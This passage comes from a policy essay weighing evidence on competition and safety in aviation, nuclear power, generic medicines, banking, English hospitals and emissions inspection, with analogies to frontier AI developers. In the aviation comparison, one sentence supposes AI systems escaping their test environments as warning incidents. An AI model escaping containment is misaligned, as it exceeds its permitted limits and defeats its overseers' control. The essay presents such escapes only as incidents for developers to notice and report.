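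Later studies only partly agree. Raghavan and Rhoades found much the same pattern among 30 US airlines between 1980 and 2002 (Savage, *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*). But Dionne and colleagues studied 120 Canadian airlines and found that, among the small ones, those with higher margins had more accidents and those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. Skipping maintenance raises this year's margin, which could explain both results. Another study, of 133 US airlines, found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to save money on safety.

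*Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) found that US airlines had fewer accidents and serious incidents in months when market concentration rose. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, and month-to-month changes are weak evidence of a merger's lasting effect. The paper's evidence on costs was stronger. A 10 percent rise in fuel prices preceded an 8 to 9 percent rise in accidents and incidents, and airlines also broke more workplace safety rules after fuel prices rose. A monopolist would have to pay for fuel too, so competition isn't the only source of pressure to cut corners on safety.

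Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, found that people on board were more likely to be hurt in an accident when the industry was more competitive. A typical increase in competition raised the odds of injury by about 450 percent on one measure and 45 percent on another. Such a large gap between two measures of the same thing is a reason to distrust both figures. In his data, the HHI for US airlines stayed between about 720 and 1,250 from 1995 to 2018. Most estimates for frontier AI are more than twice as high, so none of these studies covered a market that concentrated.

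### Deregulation and mergers

Until 1978, the US government controlled airlines' fares and routes. Deregulation let airlines set their own fares and let new ones enter, while the FAA kept its safety rules. If competition made flying much more dangerous, accident rates should have risen afterward or at least fallen more slowly. These figures come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*:

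| Year | Accidents per 100 million miles | Fatal accidents per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 7.97 | 1.50 |
| 1970 | 2.05 | 0.30 |
| 1975 | 1.49 | 0.12 |
| 1980 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 1990 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2000 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 2010 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The US airline accident rate fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 1975, when the government still limited competition, and by another 68 percent over the next 15 years. Single years can mislead, since US airlines had one fatal accident in 1980 and seven in 1985. The figures after 1997 also include smaller aircraft that the earlier ones left out.

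Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, compared accident rates after 1978 with the trend from 1955 to 1977 and found no significant change. Accidents per flight fell by 54 percent between the decade before deregulation and the decade after. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell even faster, which suggests that airlines did not neglect maintenance. She estimates that raising an airline's margin by five percentage points cuts its accidents by about 5 percent, an improvement the whole industry made every eight months, on average, over those two decades.

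New airlines are a more plausible danger. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death per flight was about 1 in 12 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on new ones. That difference rests on three fatal accidents at three of the 19 new airlines. Savage cites other research that found that airlines that started in the early 1980s were about as safe as established ones, but those that started in the early 1990s were less safe. Deregulation may also have saved lives on the roads, because cheaper fares led some people to fly instead of drive.

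Eight large airlines merged into four between 2008 and 2013, according to GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026). Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports that fatal accidents fell from 71 in 1983–2000 to 23 in 2001–2017. But much of that improvement came before the mergers. In 2007, US airlines had one fatal accident in nearly 11 million flights.

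A falling accident rate can't show whether competition or consolidation made flying safer, because jets, navigation, training and air traffic control were improving over the same period. Safety also improved worldwide, including in countries that had no comparable mergers. The global rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*. The American mergers also may not have reduced competition much, since GAO found that fares, including fees, were lower in 2024 than in 2007 and that ultra-low-cost airlines had expanded.

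### Two aircraft makers and the 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines expected to burn about 15 percent less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering an all-new aircraft, but within weeks it launched the 737 MAX, which put new engines on an old design.

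The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The case that competition was to blame is strong. In a September 2020 report, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee listed production pressure first among five themes and attributed much of it to competition from Airbus's A320neo. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without costly simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed such training. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a concern that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification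 work and training. The design assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated wrongly, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator.

The same report supports the view that concentration was to blame. The FAA lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work, and the committee staff found cases where Boeing employees in this role didn't pass on safety concerns. FAA managers also overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. After the second crash, China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did.

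Airlines had little power to punish Boeing. Airbus had years of orders to fill, so an airline that switched would have waited a long time for its planes. It would also have helped Airbus toward a monopoly. In June 2019, while the MAX was grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them.

Yet a similar disaster had happened in a less concentrated market. In the early 1970s, McDonnell Douglas was racing to sell its DC-10 against Lockheed's TriStar, and Boeing was making large jets too. A DC-10 cargo door blew open in flight in 1972. The FAA accepted an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of ordering a fix, and two years later the same fault brought down a Turkish Airlines flight, also killing 346 people. Manufacturers can rush and regulators can be lenient even when there are more than two makers.

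Accident investigators also found causes that had little to do with the market. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including a sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. Airbus faced the same competition as Boeing but had no comparable failure, perhaps because Airbus had moved first and Boeing was trying to catch up.

The MAX fits Polborn's model, in which two is the most dangerous number of competitors. A single strong rival was enough to make Boeing hurry, but not enough to let airlines leave. A monopolist might have kept selling the older 737, and with five makers, more airlines could have switched after the crashes. This is only one case, though, and five makers might have hurried just as much.

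In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after takeoff. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that factory workers had removed the plug for repairs and hadn't put back its four bolts. The board blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing. It also faulted the FAA for ineffective oversight.

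This time the FAA acted faster, grounding 171 planes the next day. It later limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX jets a month, and raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. The cap shows that a regulator can slow down a company it can't realistically close. But it applied only to Boeing, which delivered 348 aircraft in 2024 while Airbus delivered 766. A company that expects to lose that much business to its rival has a strong reason to resist a limit or hide problems that might lead to one. A limit on both companies would avoid this, but it would also slow down a rival that had done nothing wrong.

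### Why airlines share safety data

Airlines mostly don't offer different levels of safety at different prices, although economic theory suggests they should, since that would soften price competition. Savage explains that passengers can compare fares and legroom but can't tell which of two reputable airlines is slightly safer, so the safer one couldn't charge more. Advertising a better crash record also reminds people that planes crash. Passengers can recognize a notoriously dangerous airline, though, which may help keep standards from collapsing.

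A crash can also hurt an airline's competitors. In Taiwan, an airline involved in a crash lost about 22 percent of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and other airlines' traffic fell by about 5 percent. Airlines therefore have a reason to help each other avoid accidents and little reason to keep safety lessons secret.

Pilots in the United States have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Since 2007, airlines have also pooled crew reports and flight data in ASIAS, a system run by the nonprofit MITRE. Each airline can compare itself with the industry average without seeing any other airline's data. A joint team of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies uses evidence like this to choose which hazards to address.

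These arrangements didn't depend on having few airlines. Confidential reporting began before deregulation, ASIAS began before the largest mergers, and more than 40 airlines have joined it. A trusted intermediary and legal protection for those who report seem to have mattered more. But the pooled data have gaps because airlines have some discretion over what they report. Rose noted that a careful airline may look worse than a careless one because it reports more of its incidents.

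### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI developer is more like Boeing than Delta because it designs one product that many organizations rely on. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, all 387 planes in service had to stop flying.

Aviation accidents are hard to hide, and the NTSB has to investigate every civil one in the United States, according to its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. No agency has that duty for AI, so officials may have to rely on what companies disclose, as the EU did after the Hugging Face attack. Aviation also produces many warnings for each accident. In Rose's data from the 1980s, for every million flights, airlines reported about 87 incidents and had about three accidents. AI systems that escape their test environments could provide similar warnings, but only if developers notice and report them.

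The FAA must approve a new aircraft before it carries passengers, and it spent about five years certifying the 737 MAX. AI developers replace their best models within months. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that the US government can take a model out of use, but the government has no comparable process for certifying models before release.

Pilots have an unusually strong reason to be careful because they would die with their passengers. Engineers and executives at Boeing weren't on most of the flights they put at risk, and AI developers are similarly distant from most of the people their models could harm. AI developers would share the danger only in a catastrophe large enough to reach everyone, a kind that aviation has never had to prevent.

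Data sharing may be the easiest part of aviation's system to copy. METR or a government institute could collect incident reports from every AI developer, as MITRE does for airlines. Airlines can share data on rough landings without helping rivals win customers, but evidence about what a new AI model can do might help a rival build one. Anthropic gave that reason for redacting METR's report.

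## What do nuclear power and medicines show?

American nuclear power comes closer than aviation to a controlled test of competition. Around 2000, nearly half of the country's reactors moved from regulated monopolies into competitive markets. The rest stayed in regulated monopolies, and the same safety regulator oversaw both groups. Generic medicines show what can happen when companies compete almost entirely on price, though they don't offer a similar test.

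### From local monopolies to competing fleets

Until the late 1990s, American reactors belonged to utilities that typically had a monopoly on electricity in their area. A state commission set each utility's prices to cover its costs plus a return on its investments. If a reactor broke down, the utility ran a more expensive plant instead, and its customers usually paid the difference, so the company lost little.

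Several states then opened electricity generation to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the nation's 103 reactors to independent power producers or moved them into unregulated subsidiaries. The new owners sold power at market prices, so an idle reactor cost them money. The owners also became fewer and larger. In the mid-1990s, the average reactor's operator ran fewer than three other reactors. By 2009, the average was more than six, and the three largest companies controlled about a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

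Davis and Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that reactors' operating performance rose by 10 percent with these changes, mainly because outages became shorter. Their 2011 draft used each reactor's monthly output from 1970 to 2009 to compare the change at reactors that left the regulated system with the change at those that stayed. The reactors that left gained about 10 percentage points more, measured as a share of the output each reactor was designed to produce. The reactors that stayed averaged 87 percent in 2000.

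Some of the gain might have come anyway. Ten reactors were out of service for at least a year between 1996 and 1998, and utilities later sold seven of them. A reactor that has just had its worst years is likely to improve under any owner. But when Davis and Wolfram left out reactors with these long outages, the estimated gain fell only somewhat.

They also tried to separate the effect of competition from that of size. A large operator can employ its own specialists and spread good practices among its plants. FirstEnergy, for example, held a call every morning to discuss potential problems at its plants. In the draft, each additional reactor a company ran raised output at its other reactors by about half a percentage point. Going from three other reactors to six would therefore add about 1.4 points, a small part of the total gain.

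That estimate was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though it was larger and significant among reactors that never left the regulated system. The two effects are hard to tell apart because companies mostly grew by buying the same reactors that were entering competitive markets. The new owners might also have improved the reactors through better management, even without competition.

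Results from other countries also suggest that competition alone doesn't explain the gain. Benson (2019) extended the analysis to reactors worldwide in *Unbundling the Atom* and found that restructuring's effects on reliability varied widely, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

### Did safety suffer?

A company can keep a reactor running longer by maintaining it well or by putting off repairs. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at the reactors that entered competitive markets. She used the same kind of comparison as Davis and Wolfram. Before the sales began, the two groups of reactors had statistically similar safety records. An earlier version of the study, in her thesis *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), gives these estimates:

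| Measure | Years | Change | Change after adjusting for output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes and shutdowns | 1988–2009 | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | 1991–2009 | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | 1996–2009 | −35% | −42% |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | 1974–2008 | −25% | −93% |
| Average exposure per worker | 1974–2008 | −18% | −69% |

Hausman chose these measures partly because operators would find them hard to hide. For example, the electricity grid's meters record a sudden loss of power.

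The unadjusted changes better reflect the danger to people living near a plant, which depends on how many accidents happen each year. None of those changes is significant at the 5 percent level. For unplanned power changes, the data are consistent with anything from a 36 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. The adjusted figures account for reactors having more chances to go wrong when they run more. After this adjustment, the falls in unplanned power changes and enforcement actions are significant, but the radiation estimates are too imprecise to be very informative.

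Even the improvement in unplanned power changes is in dispute. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that competition made reactors safer is therefore fairly weak, but neither side found that it made them less safe. Hausman also generally found no effect from the number of reactors a company owned.

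These results don't depend on customers preferring careful operators. Customers have no reason to, because safe and dangerous reactors produce identical electricity. Owners still had a reason to be careful, because many faults that endanger a reactor also stop it from running. Davis and Wolfram estimate that a typical plant earned about $120,000 in profit from each additional hour of operation. At that rate, a month-long outage would cost it roughly $86 million.

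AI developers have a similar reason to prevent faults that interrupt their service. But a developer can keep earning money from a model that helps someone write a computer virus. The government could change that by suspending the model, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. At Anthropic's October revenue rate, a suspension of all its models would cost the company about $220 million a day in sales.

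Hausman points out similar gaps in the owners' incentives. Poor storage of used fuel or weak security at the gates may not reduce a reactor's output. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant over such problems, but only if it notices them. An owner also has less to lose from skipping repairs when a reactor is about to close permanently. An AI developer on the verge of bankruptcy might reason the same way.

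Meltdowns are too rare for the studies to measure how competition affected their risk. By the end of 2009, the reactors that changed status had run for roughly 400 reactor-years in competitive markets. If a well-run reactor has one meltdown in 10,000 years on average, and competition doubled that rate, the chance of seeing no meltdown in 400 reactor-years would fall only from 96 to 92 percent. Researchers therefore have to rely on smaller incidents and hope that these have the same causes as meltdowns.

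### Why American operators police each other

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other operators realized that an accident at one plant could lead to the closure of all plants, and that same year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' reactors and spreads good practices among them. In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, Rees reports that safety practices were appalling before the accident and credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed.

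INPO grades each plant, and chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting. It can also take its criticism to a company's board. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticized management to the owner's board, and within months the company's top two executives were leaving.

Operators also share the cost of accidents. Under the law in force in 2010, a company had to buy $375 million of private insurance. If an accident caused more damage than that, every company in the industry had to contribute up to about $112 million for each reactor it owned. With 104 reactors, the pool came to about $11.6 billion, and the federal government was responsible for anything beyond it. A company with 17 reactors could therefore owe $1.9 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

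The pool makes an operator care about its neighbors' safety, but it may weaken the operator's concern about its own, since others would pay much of the cost of an accident. Inspections help with this. The NRC's power to close plants also gives operators a reason to listen to INPO's private criticism before a problem becomes public.

This system didn't depend on having few companies. In the early 1980s, more than forty American utilities had nuclear plants in operation or under construction. They weren't competing for customers, which probably made it easier to share what they knew, but INPO continued its work after many reactors entered competitive markets. The operators all faced the threat of losing their business because of someone else's mistake.

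AI developers might feel a similar threat if they expected governments to respond to one company's accident by restricting all of them. So far, the US government has acted against individual companies. A developer may even gain from a rival's accident, as OpenAI could have gained customers while Fable 5 was suspended. Unlike the voluntary White House Accord, a shared liability pool would give each developer a direct financial reason to worry about the others' safety.

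### Fukushima and a captured regulator

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out the power needed to cool its reactors. Three of them melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, faced little competition. It dominated the electricity market in the Tokyo region and still had a monopoly on supplying households there.

Japan's parliament set up a commission to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. After 900 hours of hearings, it concluded that the relationship between the plant's operator, TEPCO, and its regulator, NISA, amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. TEPCO had known since 2006 that flooding could cut off the plant's power. But NISA never told the company to prepare for severe flooding, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*. NISA recommended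 some improvements without requiring them, and TEPCO didn't make them on its own.

TEPCO neglected a known danger even though it wasn't racing a rival. Defenses against a large tsunami would have cost money immediately and might never have been needed. NISA had only a few companies to watch, but it still wasn't a strict regulator. Japan's roughly ten regional utilities lobbied together, which fits Olson's argument that small groups organize easily.

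NISA was also captured because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so it might have been lenient even if Japan had had thirty utilities. Japan replaced it with a more independent regulator in 2012. Governments that want their own AI companies to beat foreign rivals may face the same conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it, however many companies they have.

Peer pressure also failed, even though TEPCO belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which shares good practices much as INPO does. In the United States, the NRC backed up INPO, while the commission found that Japan's regulator had largely served the industry. Measures like Hausman's might not have helped either, because a plant can run for years with few fires and few sudden shutdowns even if its backup generators are in a basement that could flood.

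### Cheap medicines and neglected factories

When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell generic versions. These must contain the same active ingredient, so hospitals usually choose between them by price. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) studied the consequences in *Drug Shortages* (2019), which covers 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017. Most were old drugs with generic versions, and 63 percent were injections, which companies have to make in sterile conditions. The injections had a median price of about $11 before they ran short.

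Problems with manufacturing or quality preceded 62 percent of the shortages, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Calls for Rating System to Mitigate Drug Shortages*. Unexpected demand accounted for another 12 percent and natural disasters for 5 percent, the FDA reported in *To Help Reduce Drug Shortages, We Need Manufacturers to Sell Quality*. Shortages can hurt patients even if no bad medicine reaches them. In one survey the FDA cites, 56 percent of hospitals had changed patients' care or delayed treatment because of shortages.

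The FDA blames drug shortages on a "race to the bottom" in prices. Hospitals buy through large purchasing groups, and the four biggest had about 90 percent of the market for medical supplies in 2018. Some contracts let a group leave as soon as another manufacturer offers a lower price. Penalties for failing to deliver are often weak. Buyers rarely know which factory made a drug, let alone how well the company maintains it. FDA inspectors check that factories meet a minimum standard but don't measure how far they exceed it.

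An invented example shows how price competition can lead to poor quality. Five companies sell the same injection, which costs $2.00 a vial to make, plus 20 cents for proper upkeep of the factory. One company skips the upkeep and charges $2.10. Hospitals can't see the difference, so the others have to match its price. A company that still does the upkeep loses 10 cents on every vial, so it has to skip the upkeep too or leave the market.

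Years later, one of the neglected factories breaks down. The FDA says modernizing a factory can cost more than $100 million. At 10 cents a vial and 20 million vials a year, the injection earns its maker $2 million a year, so earning back $100 million would take 50 years. If the factory makes ten such drugs, the company could recover the money in five years, but it may prefer to use the new equipment for something more profitable. In either case, the company may stop supplying the injection.

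The FDA found lasting price increases for only 18 percent of the drugs that ran short, whereas in a textbook market a shortage would push up the price and attract new suppliers. A new supplier also needs FDA approval and possibly a new source of ingredients. Many generic drugs end up with very few makers. The FDA cites research in which 40 percent of generic markets had a single manufacturer and the median market had two.

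Strong price competition can therefore cause poor quality and, later, concentration. The few companies left may also have little money for improvements, because large buyers can still press them for low prices and a company that left might return if prices rose.

The FDA's evidence for this account is weaker than Hausman's for reactors. The agency relied on shortage records, earlier research and conversations with the industry, and had no comparison group to show what would have happened under less competition. Manufacturers have an interest in blaming low prices for their problems. Some old drugs also have so few patients that one factory could always have supplied them all. Still, the agency's explanation fits the kinds of drugs that run short. Pharmaceutical Executive notes that shortages most often affect cheap sterile products, many of them made by a single company.

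Reactor owners also sold an identical product to buyers who couldn't judge its safety, yet their maintenance doesn't seem to have suffered. This is probably because they had far more to lose from a stoppage than drug makers do. In Davis and Wolfram's figures, a reactor used about $7 of fuel to produce electricity worth $60. A company that earns a few cents on a vial loses little when its production line stops, even if hospitals urgently need the drug. The NRC also watched reactors very closely.

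The FDA proposed a public rating of how well companies manage quality, so that hospitals could pay more for a reliable supply. Manufacturers had objected to an earlier voluntary program because they said ratings would be arbitrary, costly and of little use to buyers. Mistral has made a similar complaint about ratings of AI developers. To work, a rating would also have to change what buyers do. The purchasing groups bear only a small part of the cost of a shortage, so they might keep choosing the cheapest drug even if they knew which factories were likely to fail.

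### When one plant supplies most of a market

In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a North Carolina factory owned by the medical company Baxter. The factory made roughly 1.5 million bags of intravenous fluids a day, about 60 percent of what American hospitals use. Hospitals rationed fluids and postponed operations. The FDA allowed emergency imports, but Baxter needed about five weeks to restart its first production line and didn't return to normal output until early 2025.

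The other manufacturers couldn't fill such a large gap. According to the FDA's report, drug factories typically run at more than 80 percent of capacity. If the companies with the remaining 40 percent of the market had been running at 80 percent, full production would have met only half of normal demand. Less than two weeks after Helene, another hurricane threatened a Florida factory owned by B. Braun, a second major supplier. The government helped move truckloads of its IV fluids to safety, and the factory escaped serious damage.

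Low prices were only one reason for the concentration. IV fluids are also heavy and bulky, which favors very large factories. Poor maintenance didn't cause the flood, but low prices did make it unattractive to keep a spare factory idle in case of a disaster. Hospitals and manufacturers had a warning in 2017, when Hurricane Maria disrupted Baxter's plants in Puerto Rico and caused a shortage of small IV bags. Seven years later, one factory still supplied most of the country's IV fluids.

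Having more companies doesn't necessarily make a market safer from this kind of failure if most production stays in one place. Baxter could have reduced the danger without losing market share by dividing its output among several factories. The AI equivalent would be a developer that can serve its customers from data centers in several regions.

Customers still pay more for a better model, so frontier AI is far from a cheap generic product. But open-weight models may make developers' products interchangeable for many uses. If a price war followed, developers would be tempted to cut spending on safety work that customers can't see. Some would eventually leave the market, and the survivors could have a larger share and a weaker safety program than before the price war.

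## What do banks, hospitals and inspectors show?

A price war could leave AI developers with less money for safety, but high profits wouldn't necessarily make them careful. Economists have argued for decades about whether high profits make banks careful. English hospitals and American car inspectors provide clearer tests, because researchers could compare areas with many competitors to areas with few.

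### Do protected profits make banks cautious?

Governments insure bank deposits so that customers don't all withdraw their money when they hear rumors of trouble. This gives depositors little reason to care how the bank invests. The bank's owners keep the profits from a risky bet, while the insurer covers much of the loss if the bet fails. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why this arrangement worked well in the United States for about 50 years and then ran into major problems in the early 1980s. He blamed competition. Regulation had kept rivals out, which made a bank's license, or charter, valuable, and a bank that failed would lose its charter.

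Suppose a bank's owners can make a bet with an even chance of earning them $10 million or sinking the bank. If they would lose a charter and capital worth $30 million, the bet costs them $10 million on average, so they refuse it. If new rivals have reduced the value of the charter and capital to $5 million, the bet earns them $2.5 million on average.

In a working paper, Keeley tested this idea on 85 large American banking companies from 1970 to 1986. Banks with more valuable charters held more capital, and uninsured lenders charged them less interest, presumably because they thought these banks were safer.

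In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) reviewed the evidence and called it "mixed". They also argued that market power can make banks riskier, because borrowers choose much of the risk. A bank with few rivals can charge higher interest on loans. A business that pays 12 percent interest needs a more profitable project than one that pays 6 percent. More profitable projects tend to be riskier, so more of the bank's loans fail.

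*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) models two opposing effects of competition on bank risk. Competition lowers the interest rates on loans, so fewer borrowers default. But lower rates also reduce the income from loans that are repaid, which banks need to cover their losses on defaults. In the model, new rivals make banks safer if the market is very concentrated and riskier if it is already competitive.

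For example, suppose a bank has no capital, pays its depositors nothing and recovers half of each failed loan:

| Interest rate on loans | Share of loans that usually fail (assumed) | Share of failures that would sink the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (little competition) | 15% | 19% |
| 8% (some competition) | 5% | 14% |
| 4% (strong competition) | 4% | 7% |

The bank with some competition is the safest. Its failure rate would have to rise by nine percentage points to bankrupt it, compared with about four for the bank with little competition and three for the one with a lot.

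The data don't settle which effect is larger. *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) covers about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialized countries. In both samples, banks that faced more competition were less likely to fail. But rivals may prefer to enter prosperous places, where banks would be safer anyway.

Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) avoided this problem in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* by using a 19th-century American rule. A new national bank needed $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. Existing banks didn't have to raise more, so they gained some protection from new rivals when a census found that their town had passed 6,000 people. Banks without that protection lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail.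 The country had no federal deposit insurance then, so competition can apparently make banks riskier even without it.

Higher AI prices don't obviously make customers more reckless, so Keeley's argument is more relevant to AI. In Gan's race model, too, a more valuable ordinary business makes the first-mover prize less tempting. This favors concentration, but only if the developer would lose its business after a disaster. In 2008, governments rescued large banks because they feared the consequences of letting them fail. A government that relied on a single AI developer might rescue it too.

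### Hospitals under two price rules

England's National Health Service (NHS) has introduced competition between hospitals twice, with different rules about price. From 1991, local health authorities and some family doctors received budgets and negotiated yearly contracts with hospitals. *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) found that hospitals with more rivals nearby had higher death rates after heart attacks. The difference was small. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised a hospital's death rate by about a fifth of the normal variation between hospitals.

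Hospitals are closest together in inner cities, where patients tend to be poorer and sicker, so in a comparison at one point in time, the effects of poverty might look like effects of competition. The researchers adjusted for this, but perhaps not completely. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, instead used changes in competition during the 1990s. They again found that more competition went with more deaths, but also that it shortened waiting times. Buyers could easily check waiting times, but the government didn't publish hospitals' death rates until 1999. Hospitals seem to have shortened waits by letting parts of care that buyers couldn't see get worse.

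In 2006, the NHS gave patients a choice of at least four hospitals for planned treatment. By then it was paying hospitals a fixed national price for each patient, so they could no longer compete on price. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of 433,325 heart attack patients from 2002 to 2008. Death rates fell throughout England, from 15.6 to 12.0 percent. After the reform, they fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster in areas where competition was one standard deviation higher. For an average area, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between two equal-sized hospitals and almost four.

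*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) reached a similar conclusion. Heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). Spending per patient didn't measurably increase. An earlier version of the study estimated that the reforms saved 3,354 years of life, worth £227 million a year, according to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*. For comparison, the NHS cost about £100 billion a year.

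### Why the price rule matters

When hospitals negotiate prices, competition can make buyers more responsive to both price and quality. Quality improves only if their response to quality grows enough to outweigh their response to price. That is unlikely if buyers know exactly what each hospital charges but have little idea how many of its patients die.

When the price is fixed, a hospital has to attract patients in some other way. Suppose it receives £5,000 per patient, treatment costs £4,000, and better care would cost another £100,000 a year. If the hospital has no close rival, better care might attract only 30 more patients a year, who would bring in £30,000 after treatment costs, so the hospital would lose £70,000 by improving. If it has several rivals nearby, better care might attract 150 more patients and bring in £150,000, so the hospital would gain £50,000.

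This depends on the price being high enough. If the NHS paid only £3,800, the hospital would lose £200 on every extra patient and have a reason to deter them. Something like this may have happened with hip and knee replacements. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) found that emergency readmissions for these operations rose after the 2006 reform at hospitals with more rivals. At a hospital with an average number of rivals, they rose by 0.57 percentage points for hips, from 5.72 percent, and by 0.30 points for knees, from 1.9 percent. Readmissions did not change for heart bypass patients. The researchers estimate that hospitals were losing more money on hips and knees than on bypasses.

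Critics have also questioned the finding that competition saved heart attack patients. These patients usually go to the nearest hospital, so hospitals weren't competing for them. Cooper and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, since hospitals can't improve their figures by picking healthier patients. But competition for planned operations could help heart attack patients only by improving the whole hospital, for instance through better management.

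*Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) took account of the type of heart attack and let the effects of age, illness and other patient characteristics change after 2006. This shrank the estimated fall in heart attack deaths to 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.91 points to a rise of 0.56. Deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 points, compared with an average rate of 3.5 percent, though that result was barely significant. Stroke deaths didn't clearly change.

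Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, questioned whether the evidence from the two periods supported the government's plans for more competition. In 2019, Britain's competition authority reported that its own research showed competition benefits patients. The Health Foundation replied in *'Hospital mergers increase death and harm'?* (2019) that the analysis couldn't support that conclusion.

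The contrast between the two periods is therefore suggestive but not firmly established. Frontier AI looks more like the hospitals of the 1990s, because developers set their own prices and customers can judge a model's cost and speed much better than its chance of causing a disaster. A common rule on the pace of development would resemble a fixed price in that developers could no longer win by developing faster. They would then compete harder on other things, but safety would be one of them only if customers could recognize a safer model.

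### When the customer wants a lenient inspector

Car owners want their cars to pass inspection, even if they pollute. Many American states leave emissions tests to private garages, which the owners choose and pay. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose a customer after failing that customer's car.

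According to the paper, competition is especially likely to have this effect when garages can't compete freely on price. The same mechanism may have helped hospital patients. Sellers who can't lower their prices offer more of something else that customers want. Patients want to survive, but many car owners want a lenient inspector, and other people breathe most of the pollution from their cars.

An invented example shows how rivals can change an inspector's decision. A regular customer is worth $500 in future business, and passing a car that should fail carries an expected penalty of $200. If there are few other garages, failing the car might lose the customer 20 percent of the time, an expected loss of $100, so the inspector does better by being honest. If there are many, the chance might be 60 percent and the expected loss $300, so the inspector does better by cheating. A government could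 make honesty the better choice without closing any garages by raising the expected penalty above $300. Bennett and colleagues also cite theories in which a monopoly inspector is less corrupt than two competing ones.

Stricter standards don't help much if inspectors can adjust the results. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars that the new limits should have put at risk of failing passed immediately. It is unlikely that so many owners had repaired their cars in time.

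Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings as Fitch's share grew. Their ratings also became worse at predicting defaults and less correlated with the interest rates that investors demanded.

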